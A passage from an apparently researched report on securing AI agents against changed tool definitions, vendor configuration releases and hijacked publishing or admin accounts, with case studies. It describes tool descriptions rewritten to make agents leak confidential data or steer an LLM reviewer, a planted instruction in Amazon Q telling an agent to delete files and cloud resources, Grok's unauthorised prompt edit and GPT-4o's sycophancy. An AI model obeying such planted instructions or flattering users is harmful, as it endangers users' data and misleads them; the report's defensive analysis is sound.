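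The program should hash each tool separately rather than the whole list. Under the specification, a server may give users different lists based on their permissions, so two employees can see different sets of tools even when no tool has changed. Separate hashes also prevent a false alarm when the server lists the same tools in a different order.

The hash should cover the whole definition, including the name, description, schemas and annotations (labels that describe how the tool behaves). *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal project by jkelly-dev1, tried eight kinds of change and found that hashing only what the approval dialog displayed caught one of them.

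The program must also prepare the text the same way every time before hashing it. Bharti describes a check that wrongly reported 34 of 781 stored results as out of date because the original program had removed surrounding spaces before calculating its hashes and the check had not.

Hashing detects only changes made after a tool is approved. If the approved description already contains a hidden instruction, the hash will still match, so someone has to read the full definition before approving the tool.

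### One description, two edits

Suppose a company approves an invented tool that finds meeting rooms. The operator later considers two edits:

| Version | Description | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | "Finds a free meeting room. Needs the date, the start time and the number of people." | The agent sends three details |
| First edit | "Finds an available meeting room. Needs the date, the start time and the number of people." | The agent sends the same three details |
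| Second edit | "Finds a free meeting room. Needs the date, the start time, the number of people and the subject of the meeting." | The agent also sends the meeting's subject |

The reviewer can't tell from the hash which edit matters, because both change it, so the reviewer needs to see the old and new text side by side. The first edit is cosmetic. With the second, the agent will send confidential information to an outside company if the subject is, for example, "Closing the Leeds office". The second edit looks as harmless as the first, and the operator may have a good reason for it, such as showing the subject on a screen outside the room.

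The operator could get the same result by adding an optional input called `subject` to the schema without changing the description. A hash of the description would still match, but a hash of the whole definition would not.

A company can sort changes with a few rules. It can automatically accept differences in ordinary spacing by removing them before calculating the hash. If only the wording has changed, the company can hold the change in a queue while the agent keeps using the approved description. This works for the first edit but could fail if the operator has also changed the tool itself.

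The tool should stop working until a person approves the change if the new definition does any of the following:

- adds a tool or an input, or changes a default value
- asks for more information, or mentions files, passwords or other tools
- tells the agent what to do before or after using the tool, or what to keep from the user

A language model can help find such changes, but it shouldn't be able to approve them, because whoever wrote the description could include text meant to persuade the model that the change is harmless.

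### Which changes each control catches

The controls catch different changes, so a company that uses only one will miss some of them.

| Change | Allowlist by address or command | Fixed version | Hash of the whole definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remote operator rewrites a description | Misses it | Usually not available | Catches it |
| A new version of a local package behaves differently, as with postmark-mcp | Catches it only if the command includes the version | Prevents it | Catches it only if the definition also changes |
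| Someone replaces the command behind an approved name, as in the Cursor flaw | Catches it | Does not help | Too late, because the command runs before the server sends its tools |
| A remote tool's behaviour changes but its definition does not | Misses it | Usually not available | Misses it |

For the last kind of change, the company can repeat fixed test requests, as *ProbeID* did, or limit what the tool can reach. For example, if the mail server lets an email tool send only to addresses inside the company, the tool cannot copy messages to a stranger.

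### What the standard and the agents do

The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification leaves most of the protection against tool changes to the agents. Servers that support change notices should send them, but only to agents that have asked for them. Agents must treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. The security section recommends asking users to confirm sensitive operations and logging tool use, but the specification does not require agents to store hashes or ask for approval again when a tool's definition changes.

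A proposal called SEP-1766 would have servers publish a hash of each tool. It was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), and it is not in the list of changes that Model Context Protocol (2026) published with the July revision. Published hashes would make comparison easier, but a dishonest operator could publish a new hash with each new description, so the customer would still need to keep its own record of the approved hashes.

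When a server sends notice that its tools have changed, Claude Code fetches the new list. Anthropic's description of this step doesn't mention a new approval. Permission rules identify tools by name, so a rule that allows `find_room` would still allow it after either of the edits above. Claude Code does protect the first approval, since a downloaded project can't approve its own servers until the user trusts the folder.

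Changes may also reach Claude Code late. It listens for change notices over an open connection to servers that use the newest version of the standard. If that connection keeps dropping, Claude Code can wait about six hours before trying again, keeping the old tool list until then. An operator who withdraws a dangerous tool can't assume that every agent has stopped offering it. In *MCP*, a feature request on Cursor's forum, a user writes that Cursor's command-line agent ignores change notices until the session restarts.

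Companies that want hash checks can put another program between the agent and its servers. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification describes one that compares each tool's description and schema with a stored record. *mcpseal*, a free tool on PyPI, the public library of Python packages, saves the hashes in a file alongside a project's code and blocks any tool that no longer matches. Developers can then review a changed hash the way they review code changes. The company also has to keep the checking program up to date and control who can change it.

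### The cost of asking again

Cursor's rule of asking after every change is simple and safe, but it could produce many prompts if an agent applied it to tool descriptions. According to trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, routine updates often reword descriptions and set off alerts. People may stop reading prompts that are nearly always harmless. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those approvals were probably correct, but a person who expects to click "yes" is more likely to miss a harmful request.

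The number of prompts depends on whom the company asks. Suppose it has 300 developers and 40 approved servers, and each developer uses ten of them. If servers change as often as the registry entries in Bharti's study, 11.9% will change within 30 days. Asking every affected developer once about each changed server would produce

300 × 10 × 0.119 = 357 prompts

A central reviewer would have to consider only the servers that changed:

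40 × 0.119 = 4.76, or about five servers

The registry rate is only a rough guide to how often tool definitions change, but the saving would be similar at other rates. A central reviewer also has time to compare the old and new text, whereas a developer mid-task mainly wants the agent to continue. But a blocked tool stays unavailable until the reviewer responds, so someone must cover the queue when the reviewer is away.

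The company can reduce the work further by turning off tools that nobody needs. Microsoft advises its customers to disable the "Allow all" option for tool servers and select individual tools. If the agent uses only three of a server's twenty tools, the reviewer doesn't need to read changes to the other seventeen.

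## Releasing a configuration change and judging how a vendor does it

A company can review a tool's new description before its agents use it, but it can rarely review the vendor's own changes to flags, prompts and server-side checks, so it depends on how carefully the vendor releases them. The best public evidence of that care comes from vendors' reports on their own failures, which describe the problems their checks missed.

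### The steps of a careful release

Suppose an agent's maker wants to edit one configuration file to let the agent read up to 200 search results instead of 50 and to add the sentence "Keep explanations short" to the system prompt. A careful release has seven steps.

1. A second person reviews the change. They may know that the prompt already contains a rule about length, or ask why two unrelated changes are going out together.
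2. A program validates the file. It rejects a missing value, a limit of 2,000,000 results, or a file too large for the versions already installed.
3. The vendor runs the agent on a set of tasks with the old configuration and the new one. This may show that shorter explanations come with worse code, which no validator could detect.
4. A small first group gets the change, often employees and then perhaps 1% of installations. Real machines have old versions, odd settings and half-finished sessions that test machines lack.
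5. The vendor waits, because some faults appear only after an hour, or when a user returns to a session the next morning.
6. The vendor widens the release in stages and checks its measurements at each one. A fault that affects one customer in 500 may not show up in the first group.
7. If something goes wrong, the vendor rolls back to the previous configuration. This is fastest when a program can do it without waiting for a person.

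Engineers call a test on a small first group a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas.

Facebook needed such a process early, and Tang and colleagues there described its process in a 2015 paper, *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook*, which acolyer (2015) and muratbuffalo (2016) summarised. Thousands of engineers changed the site's configuration thousands of times a day, more often than they changed its code, and configuration errors were a major cause of outages.

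The company, now called Meta, has since automated much of the testing. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, an account by a Meta engineer, explains that a change can reach more than a million servers within seconds. At first, engineers tested changes by hand. They might put a new value on one of a service's 12 machines, wait, and compare that machine with the other 11. They had to know which services a change could break and which measurements to watch.

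The owners of each service now write a test plan that specifies which machines to use, how long to wait and what counts as healthy. Meta's system tracks which services read which configuration, runs the plans for every enrolled service that a change could affect, and blocks the change if any plan fails. The system covers more than 80% of the services whose failure could cause a large problem.

Adding more checks also produces more false alarms. Suppose 20 independent checks each pass a harmless change 98% of the time. The chance that all 20 pass is

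0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

The system would therefore block about one harmless change in three, and engineers would start looking for ways around it. Meta finds unreliable checks by running them on a configuration that no program reads, which cannot break anything. It then skips the checks that fail too often. This cut the average failure rate of individual checks by more than two-thirds, although a skipped check might have caught one large problem since then.

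Meta's *Trust But Canary* (2026), a podcast episode, argues that faster development with AI increases the need for these safeguards. Meta also uses machine learning to reduce needless alerts and to find out sooner which change caused a fault.

### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

In March 2026, users began complaining that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the problem to three changes in the software around the model. Anthropic had not degraded the models, and customers who called them directly through its API were unaffected.

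On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. This setting controls how long the model thinks. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster.

Anthropic explained this change in a dialog inside the product, and users could switch back. Most stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. Even when users know about a change and can undo it, the default still determines what most of them get. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, 34 days after making it.

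The second change was meant to make old sessions cheaper and faster to resume. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can refer back to why it made each edit. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing reasoning at every later turn in that session.

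The bug left Claude Code with less and less record of why it had made its choices as it kept working. Users reported that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug also stopped Claude Code from reusing work Anthropic's servers had already cached, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their limits faster than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April in version 2.1.101, after 15 days.

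Human reviewers, automated reviewers, several kinds of automated test and Anthropic's own staff had all missed the bug. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most terminal sessions. An experiment running only inside Anthropic also made it harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took over a week.

Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case. Willison (2026), commenting on the report, counted 11 idle sessions open on his machine and estimated that he spends more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. A vendor that starts a fresh session for every test will miss faults that users like him encounter daily.

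The third change was a length limit in the system prompt. Anthropic was about to release Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, so it told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic saw no decline in several weeks of internal testing and released the instruction with the new model on 16 April.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran broader tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days, on 20 April, in version 2.1.116.

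InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that one user afterwards still found instructions in the prompt telling the model to be brief. The phrases the user quoted differ from the April instruction, so they may have come from other parts of the prompt.

The three changes started on different dates and affected different groups of users, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. At first, Anthropic could hardly tell the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems, and many employees were using a different build from the public one.

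Anthropic promised several changes to its process:

- More of its staff will use the exact public build.
- Every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and Anthropic will keep testing the effect of individual lines.
- Changes meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might make the agent less capable will get a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout.
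- New tools will make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and an improved code-review tool will read related repositories. When Anthropic reran its reviewer on the faulty code with that extra context, Opus 4.7 found the caching bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

It also reset all subscribers' usage limits and said it would explain product decisions in more depth on X and GitHub. The promises address the failures well, but customers can't check from outside whether most of them are kept. They can ask for the test results behind a particular change, such as the shorter system prompt that some cloud customers began receiving on 27 October.

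### The GPT-4o update that testers doubted

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn a model update that had done well in its tests. The company rolled out the update, a new version of GPT-4o, in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

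According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a training signal, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a comparison seemed to like it.

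Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because results from users were positive. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. A larger first group or a longer wait might not have helped, because people who enjoy flattery will rate it highly. A staged release can catch only problems that the vendor measures or that someone has the authority to act on.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt edit, a remote configuration change, was the faster remedy, although a remote change had also caused the problem.

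OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected users to find the change subtle. It has since promised to announce such updates and explain their known limitations. It also promised to block a release over behaviour problems even when the measurements look good, and to consider letting volunteers try some updates first.

### Four failures that stopped machines

The next four failures come from security software and internet services, which have long depended on configuration that changes by the minute.

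| Failure | Trigger | Missing safeguard | Reach | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | A detection rule used a 21st input, but the program supplied 20 | Staged release of rules; a check for missing inputs | More than eight million Windows devices | File withdrawn after 78 minutes; about 99% of sensors online ten days later |
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | A policy entry contained blank fields | Error handling; a feature flag; gradual copying of policy data | Google Cloud and Workspace customers worldwide | Faulty code switched off within 40 minutes; up to 2 hours 40 minutes in one large region |
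| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A data file exceeded the program's limit | Handling of oversized files; staged release of configuration | Most of the company's core traffic | Main traffic back after about three hours; all services after almost six |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | A kill switch triggered an old bug | Staged release of configuration; a test of the switch on that type of rule | About 28% of the web traffic it handles | 25 minutes |

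CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor watches a computer for attacks, using detection rules that the company sends from its servers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the faulty file as part of regular operations, and the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the file passed the checks. The definition for one kind of rule listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never tried to read it.

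One of the new rules required a specific value for the 21st input, which was missing. The program that validated the file also expected 21 inputs, and approved the file. When CrowdStrike's sensor looked for the missing input, it read memory it should not have accessed and crashed Windows. The file was live from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed.

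CrowdStrike puts each new sensor version through Microsoft's certification tests with the rules current at that time. Rules sent to the sensor later don't go through those tests. Apple's review of *Fortnite* likewise didn't cover changes sent after the review. CrowdStrike now releases rules to successively larger groups, waiting after each, and lets customers choose when and where to receive them.

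Google had released its faulty code region by region, according to the company's own report, which Ventrata, a customer, reproduced on its status page in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The code, added on 29 May, checked policies for every request to Google's services, but the gradual release never ran the faulty part because no policy then in use activated it. Two weeks later, someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds, and the code crashed in every region.

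Google had built an off switch for this code, so most regions recovered quickly. In the largest regions, all the restarting programs contacted the same database at once and overloaded it. Google believes a feature flag would have exposed the fault in staging, because it would have turned the new check on gradually, starting with internal projects. A wrongly set flag can also cause an outage. The previous month, a configuration change mistakenly disabled a feature flag and caused problems for 8 hours 42 minutes, according to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025).

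In November 2025, Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database, and a query began returning duplicate rows (Cloudflare, 2025). The query supplied a file of traits, called features, that Cloudflare's software uses to recognise bots. The file normally had about 60 features, but the duplicates raised the number above the software's limit of 200.

Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network. While the permission change was spreading through the database, some files were good and others bad, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Engineers at first suspected an attack. They ended the main outage by sending out an old file.

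Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare (2025) was protecting customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. It began gradually releasing a larger memory buffer, then noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the new size. Engineers turned the tool off through a separate system that reaches every server within seconds. They followed the standard procedure for the kill switch, but nobody had used it on that type of rule before, and doing so triggered a bug that had been in the code for years.

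Cloudflare (2026) acknowledges that it had long released software in monitored stages while sending configuration everywhere at once. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes the repairs, which took until April 2026. Most internal configuration changes now go out gradually, with automatic rollback. If a program can't read a new configuration, it keeps the last good one. More than 200 staff practised reaching essential tools for when the normal routes are down.

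In one of its systems, Cloudflare sends changes to free customers first. This reduces the harm a faulty change does to paying customers, but it exposes free customers to the faults. Anyone who deploys an agent should ask whether they are in the group that their vendor updates first.

AI services have outages of the same kind. On 27 February 2026, Google Cloud (2026) changed the configuration of a safety filter shared by all Gemini models. For 1 hour 58 minutes, requests to all Gemini models failed more often for customers in US regions and on the global endpoint. Falling back to another Gemini model would not have helped, because it depended on the same filter. Google restored the old configuration and promised mandatory validation checks during rollouts.

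### Why a bad prompt lasts longer than a bad file

A crash is easy to detect. On 5 December, Cloudflare's automatic alerts led it to declare an incident three minutes after the change. Vendors already count crashes and failed requests, so releasing a change to a small group first and waiting a short time will expose most faults of this kind before they spread.

An agent with a bad prompt still answers, edits files and finishes tasks, only somewhat worse, so ordinary health checks don't detect a problem. The first two Claude Code changes lasted 34 and 15 days, although Anthropic was receiving user complaints from early March. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, paddo (2026) argues that showing a change to 5% of users for six hours reveals nothing if the problem surfaces only in complaints three weeks later. This claim is too strong for a severe decline but right for a small one, because detecting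 a 3% drop can take a great many runs.

Vendors therefore have to do most of the checking of prompts, defaults and models before release, by testing behaviour on realistic tasks. The first group still helps if the vendor gives it enough time and reads its feedback as well as counting errors. Unattended jobs generate few complaints, and InfoQ quotes a user who pointed out that a decline in an automated pipeline may stay hidden until three tasks later.

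Some customers can supply their own evidence that an agent has changed. InfoQ also describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had become more likely to start editing before researching the problem. Anthropic's report doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic found.

Rolling back a bad prompt also repairs less than rolling back a bad file. Websites worked again once Cloudflare restored a good file and restarted its software. But after Anthropic fixed the caching bug, the code that Claude had written over the previous 15 days stayed in customers' projects. Customers who want to review that code again need to know the affected dates, versions and models, which Anthropic published.

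Some failures are neither crashes nor gradual harm. In November, the oversized file that crashed Cloudflare's new software caused no errors in the old version, but it made the old version give every visitor a bot score of zero. Sites that blocked bots would have turned away many real people. A vendor that watches only for crashes could miss this.

Staged rollouts also have limits. Microsoft's Azure Front Door service failed for eight and a half hours in October 2025, even though it had staged rollouts and a saved copy of a good configuration. According to paddo, the service lacked a test that covered two versions of its control system together.

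### Changes that cannot wait

Some security changes lose their value if they take a week to arrive. Attackers change their methods quickly, so Cloudflare sends out its bot file every few minutes, and CrowdStrike designed its rules to reach customers without a new version of the program. These updates caused two of the four outages in the table.

A release can be fast without being instant. Suppose CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the devices first and waited ten minutes. If it had noticed the crashes in that time, about

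8,000,000 × 0.01 = 80,000

devices would have crashed instead of eight million. The other 99% would have received a good rule ten minutes later than they otherwise would, which is a small price for most threats. Validation and a few automatic tests can also run in minutes. A program that keeps its last good configuration when a new one is faulty provides protection even when the vendor skips every other step.

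Cloudflare's December outage had a different cause. Cloudflare released the urgent change, a larger buffer, through its gradual system. The change that caused the outage turned off a tool that nobody needed at the time, and Cloudflare released that change through the fast system because that was the usual procedure. Vendors should use the fast system only for changes that need it, and a second person should confirm the need.

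The fast route also needs regular practice. Cloudflare's kill switch failed in a case nobody had tried. Google's off switch worked because engineers had built it along with the new code.

An urgent change to a prompt is the hardest case with an agent, because no ten-minute test can show whether the agent still does good work. If attackers are tricking an agent into sending files to a web address, the vendor can immediately block the sending tool or require the user's approval for it. Either will interrupt some legitimate work, but the effect is predictable. The vendor can then write a better instruction, test it properly and lift the restriction. When only a prompt edit will help, as with OpenAI's Sunday night edit, the vendor should treat it as temporary and replace it soon.

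### Questions that reveal a careful vendor

A vendor's general assurance that it uses "staged rollouts" is weak evidence that it releases configuration changes safely, since Google and Cloudflare both had staged rollouts for software when their configuration failed. Customers can learn more by asking specific questions.

- Do flags, prompts, model changes and server-side checks go through the same stages as program updates? If some don't, which ones, and why?
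- What was the last change you rolled back, and how did you find the fault? A vendor that has never rolled anything back is probably not measuring enough.
- Which tests do you run before changing one sentence of a prompt? Do you run them on every model that will receive it, and how small a decline could they detect?
- Do your tests include sessions that someone resumes the next day, long unattended jobs and older versions of the program?
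- How many of your own staff use the build that customers get?
- Can a tester stop a release because the agent seems wrong, even if the numbers look good? Has anyone done so?
- What does the installed program do with a configuration it can't read? It should keep the last good one or fall back to a safe state that the vendor has tested.
- Which changes can skip the stages, who approves that, and when did you last test the kill switch?
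- Are we among the first to receive a change? Can we choose a later group, or try the change with a few of our own users first?

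## Protecting the accounts that can push changes

Reviews, tests and staged releases catch honest mistakes. They protect less against someone who takes over an account that can skip them, because installed software accepts any instruction that arrives through the usual channel with valid credentials. In 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid a back door in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed them as routine.

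Five later incidents each involved the misuse of a trusted channel or account. One was at a medical company, and the other four were at companies that make or use AI tools.

### Erasing a company with its own management system

On 11 March 2026, intruders erased thousands of computers and phones at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, through the company's own device management (MDM) system. Early reports relied on unnamed sources, but Stryker (2026) confirmed in a letter five days later that the intruders had used Microsoft Intune. Intune can also deliver an agent's policy.

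According to a BleepingComputer report reproduced by Fixed Intel, the intruders took over an administrator's account and created a new Global Administrator, the most powerful kind of account in a company's Microsoft systems. They then sent the erase command between 05:00 and 08:00 UTC.

Counts of the damage differ. Handala, a group that the security firm Palo Alto Networks links to Iranian intelligence, claimed more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices, according to Krebs on Security (2026). BleepingComputer's unnamed source put the number at nearly 80,000 devices. On 30 April, Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, spoke of 40,000 wiped laptops, according to the company's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He also mentioned phones but gave no number for them.

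Lobo's figure fits the press figure, since a company with 56,000 employees could easily have another 40,000 phones and servers under management. The attackers' figure would mean more than three devices for every employee, and they had a reason to exaggerate. If 80,000 is right, the system erased devices at an average rate of

80,000 ÷ 180 minutes ≈ 444 a minute

An administrator who noticed the attack after ten minutes and stopped it at once would still have lost more than 4,000 devices.

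Stryker sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland that day. Some employees who had enrolled their own phones to read work email lost personal data. The company could not make products for almost three weeks, and its factories were not fully running again until the week of 1 April. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) acknowledges that hospitals rescheduled some operations that needed custom-made implants. Britain's National Health Service set up a temporary ordering system, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

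Stryker gave investors no total cost. Its sales grew by 2.6% in the quarter, compared with 10% to nearly 12% in each quarter of the previous year, according to MedTech Dive. One analyst calculated that sales, excluding acquisitions and currency effects, were about $317 million below forecasts. The company expected to recover most of the lost sales later in the year.

Stryker's medical products kept working because they did not depend on its office systems. For example, the hospital communication services it sells run on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and its connected beds have their own security. A company that runs agents in production can create the same separation by managing its agents through different accounts from the ones that manage staff laptops.

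Stryker employees could see by morning that something was wrong. If the intruders had instead used the same access to loosen an agent's permission rules, the laptops would have started normally and people would have kept working.

### What CISA advised

A week after the attack, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published three recommendations for protecting management systems. CISA (2026) drew on new guidance from Microsoft and wrote that the principles also apply to management software other than Intune.

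The first is least privilege, which means giving each administrator only the permissions their daily work requires. CISA applies this to the devices an administrator can act on as well as the actions they can take. If a company divides 40,000 laptops equally among ten administrators, someone who steals one account can reach 4,000 laptops instead of all of them. Most administrators' daily work also doesn't require permission to erase devices in bulk. Where the software allows it, limiting how many devices one account can erase per hour would also help.

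For an agent, the same principle separates the people who can read its logs from those who can edit its policy, and both from those who can add an administrator. It also applies to programs, so an automated job that only reports which version each laptop runs should not have a credential that can change the version.

CISA also recommends phishing-resistant sign-in. When an employee types a one-time code into a fake sign-in page, the attacker can pass the code to the real site before it expires. A security key or passkey prevents this by signing a challenge tied to the site's real address, so a response collected by a fake site won't work on the real one. This protection does not help much if the intruder controls the administrator's computer, because the intruder can wait until the administrator has signed in. Administrators should therefore push changes from a machine that they don't use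 to read email or run downloaded code.

The third recommendation is to require a second administrator's approval for high-impact changes. CISA's list includes erasing devices and changing applications, scripts, configurations and administrators' roles. Role changes matter because an intruder who can create an administrator could otherwise create the second approver too. According to the press account of the Stryker attack, the intruder did create an administrator account. Global Administrators get their power from Microsoft's identity system, not from Intune, so a company that turns on the approval rule in Intune should test whether a new Global Administrator could remove the rule or join the approvers.

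Companies that deploy agents face a similar problem when two consoles can set an agent's policy. Suppose a company delivers Claude Code's policy through Intune and requires two administrators to change it. A policy in Anthropic's cloud console takes precedence by default, so an intruder with one Owner's account could bypass the two-person rule. The cloud console therefore needs protection at least as strict, even if the company doesn't use it to deliver a policy. That means few Owners, security keys for all of them, and an alert whenever the cloud settings change.

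### An unreviewed edit to Grok's prompt

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people who mention it on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, software and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed within hours and posted examples.

xAI explained the next day that someone had changed the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, without authorisation, to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Whoever did it had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI did not name the person or report a stolen account, and its remedies were aimed at its own employees.

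This was remote configuration, since an edit to text on xAI's servers changed the replies that people received.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The second promise addresses the cause most directly, because the live system had accepted a change that skipped xAI's existing review process. Such checks work only if the server that supplies the prompt rejects any version without a recorded approval.

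xAI had received a warning three months earlier. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, and xAI removed it.

Review would not have stopped every bad change. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages after a change to code that fed into the bot. xAI said the change was live for 16 hours and did not describe it as unauthorised, so a second person might well have approved it.

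### Two releases their makers did not intend

The next two incidents involved software releases. In each, someone outside the company got unwanted content into an official version of a coding agent.

Amazon Q Developer is Amazon's coding agent, which programmers can install as an extension to the VS Code editor. Version 1.84.0, released on 17 July 2025, contained an instruction directing an agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. An outsider was able to add the instruction because an access token in Amazon's build system had broader permissions than it needed. The extension had more than 950,000 installations at the time, though not all of them received this version.

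Security researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July. The company revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the added code and released version 1.85.0 the next day. The faulty version had been available for six days, but Amazon found that a syntax error had prevented the code from running and that customers' systems were unharmed.

The harmful part was a request in ordinary English. It did not need to include destructive code, because an agent on a developer's machine may already be able to delete files and use cloud accounts. A reviewer who checks only a release's code can miss such a request, so prompts and other text in the release need the same review.

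On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of the coding agent Cline's command-line program on npm. Installing this version also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent that the user had not requested. Version 2.3.0 stayed available for about eight hours, and developers downloaded it about 4,000 times. Cline then released version 2.4.0, marked 2.3.0 as unsafe and revoked the token. Cline's VS Code extension was unaffected.

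The direct harm was small because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but an attacker could have used the same token to publish something worse. Eight days earlier, security researcher Adnan Khan had disclosed that a weakness in Cline's automated systems could expose its publishing credentials. Cline fixed the weakness quickly, but it deleted the wrong token while replacing its credentials, and the exposed one kept working.

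Cline has since moved its npm releases to an automated build system that receives a short-lived credential for each release. A thief can no longer copy a permanent token and use it days later from another computer. Anyone who can change the build system can still publish, so their accounts now need the protection that the token needed.

### Binance's internal AI tool

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Binance published a first report on 3 November. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) gives the sequence of events.

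In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that someone had tampered with. Binance detected the infection, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the intruders had already learned what he worked on and with whom. In September, they infected a second engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October, they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that authorises withdrawals.

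The attackers emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others. The withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026).

The main failure in the incident Binance described was the theft of accounts and computers. The incident is relevant here because an AI tool inside the company helped the intruders get from one employee's access to another's. Binance's report does not describe a changed feature flag, an altered prompt or a harmful agent release.

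How much it helped is unclear. Ori Segal, who runs a company that sells protection against fraudulent video calls, points out in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that no other step required AI. He lists reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software among the ordinary causes. Binance is withholding some technical details so that other attackers can't use them and plans an independent review, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı*.

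If the tool had permissions that the stolen account lacked, Binance needs to reduce the tool's permissions. If instead the tool only helped the intruders use the account's own permissions faster, Binance needs to reduce its engineers' permissions, because any tool that acts for them will have the same ones.

Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, said on 28 November that the company had loosened some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI and would now tighten them, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). Her statement makes excessive access a likely part of the explanation but doesn't show which of the two it was. Binance has invited three outside companies to audit its security.

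### What the five cases have in common

| Incident | Channel | Where the access came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stryker, March 2026 | Remote commands through device management | An administrator's account, according to press reports | At least 40,000 laptops erased |
| Grok, May 2025 | Remote configuration of a system prompt | Someone who bypassed xAI's review | Political replies to unrelated questions |
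| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Software release | A token with excessive permissions | A harmful instruction in an official version; no known damage |
| Cline, February 2026 | Software release | A stolen publishing token | An unwanted agent on developers' machines |
| Binance, October 2026 | Stolen credentials on internal systems | Engineers' infected computers and an internal AI tool | About $6.3 billion stolen |

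The case for protecting feature-flag accounts rests on their similarity to the access misused in these incidents, because none of these intruders took over a flag service and used it to change other people's agents. Someone with a flag account can reach every installation at once, as Stryker's administrators could, and can change an agent's behaviour without releasing a new version, as whoever edited Grok's prompt did.

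In all five cases, a single account, token or person could affect many machines or a large amount of money. Requiring a second approver is meant to prevent this, although Binance's intruders had access to several engineers' computers and might have been able to supply both approvals.

### The arithmetic of two approvals

Suppose ten administrators can change the policy for a company's agents, and each has a 1% chance of losing control of their account in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance that at least one account is lost is

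1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.0956, or about 9.6%

When any administrator can act alone, that is also the chance that an intruder gets the power to change every agent. The chance that exactly one account is lost is

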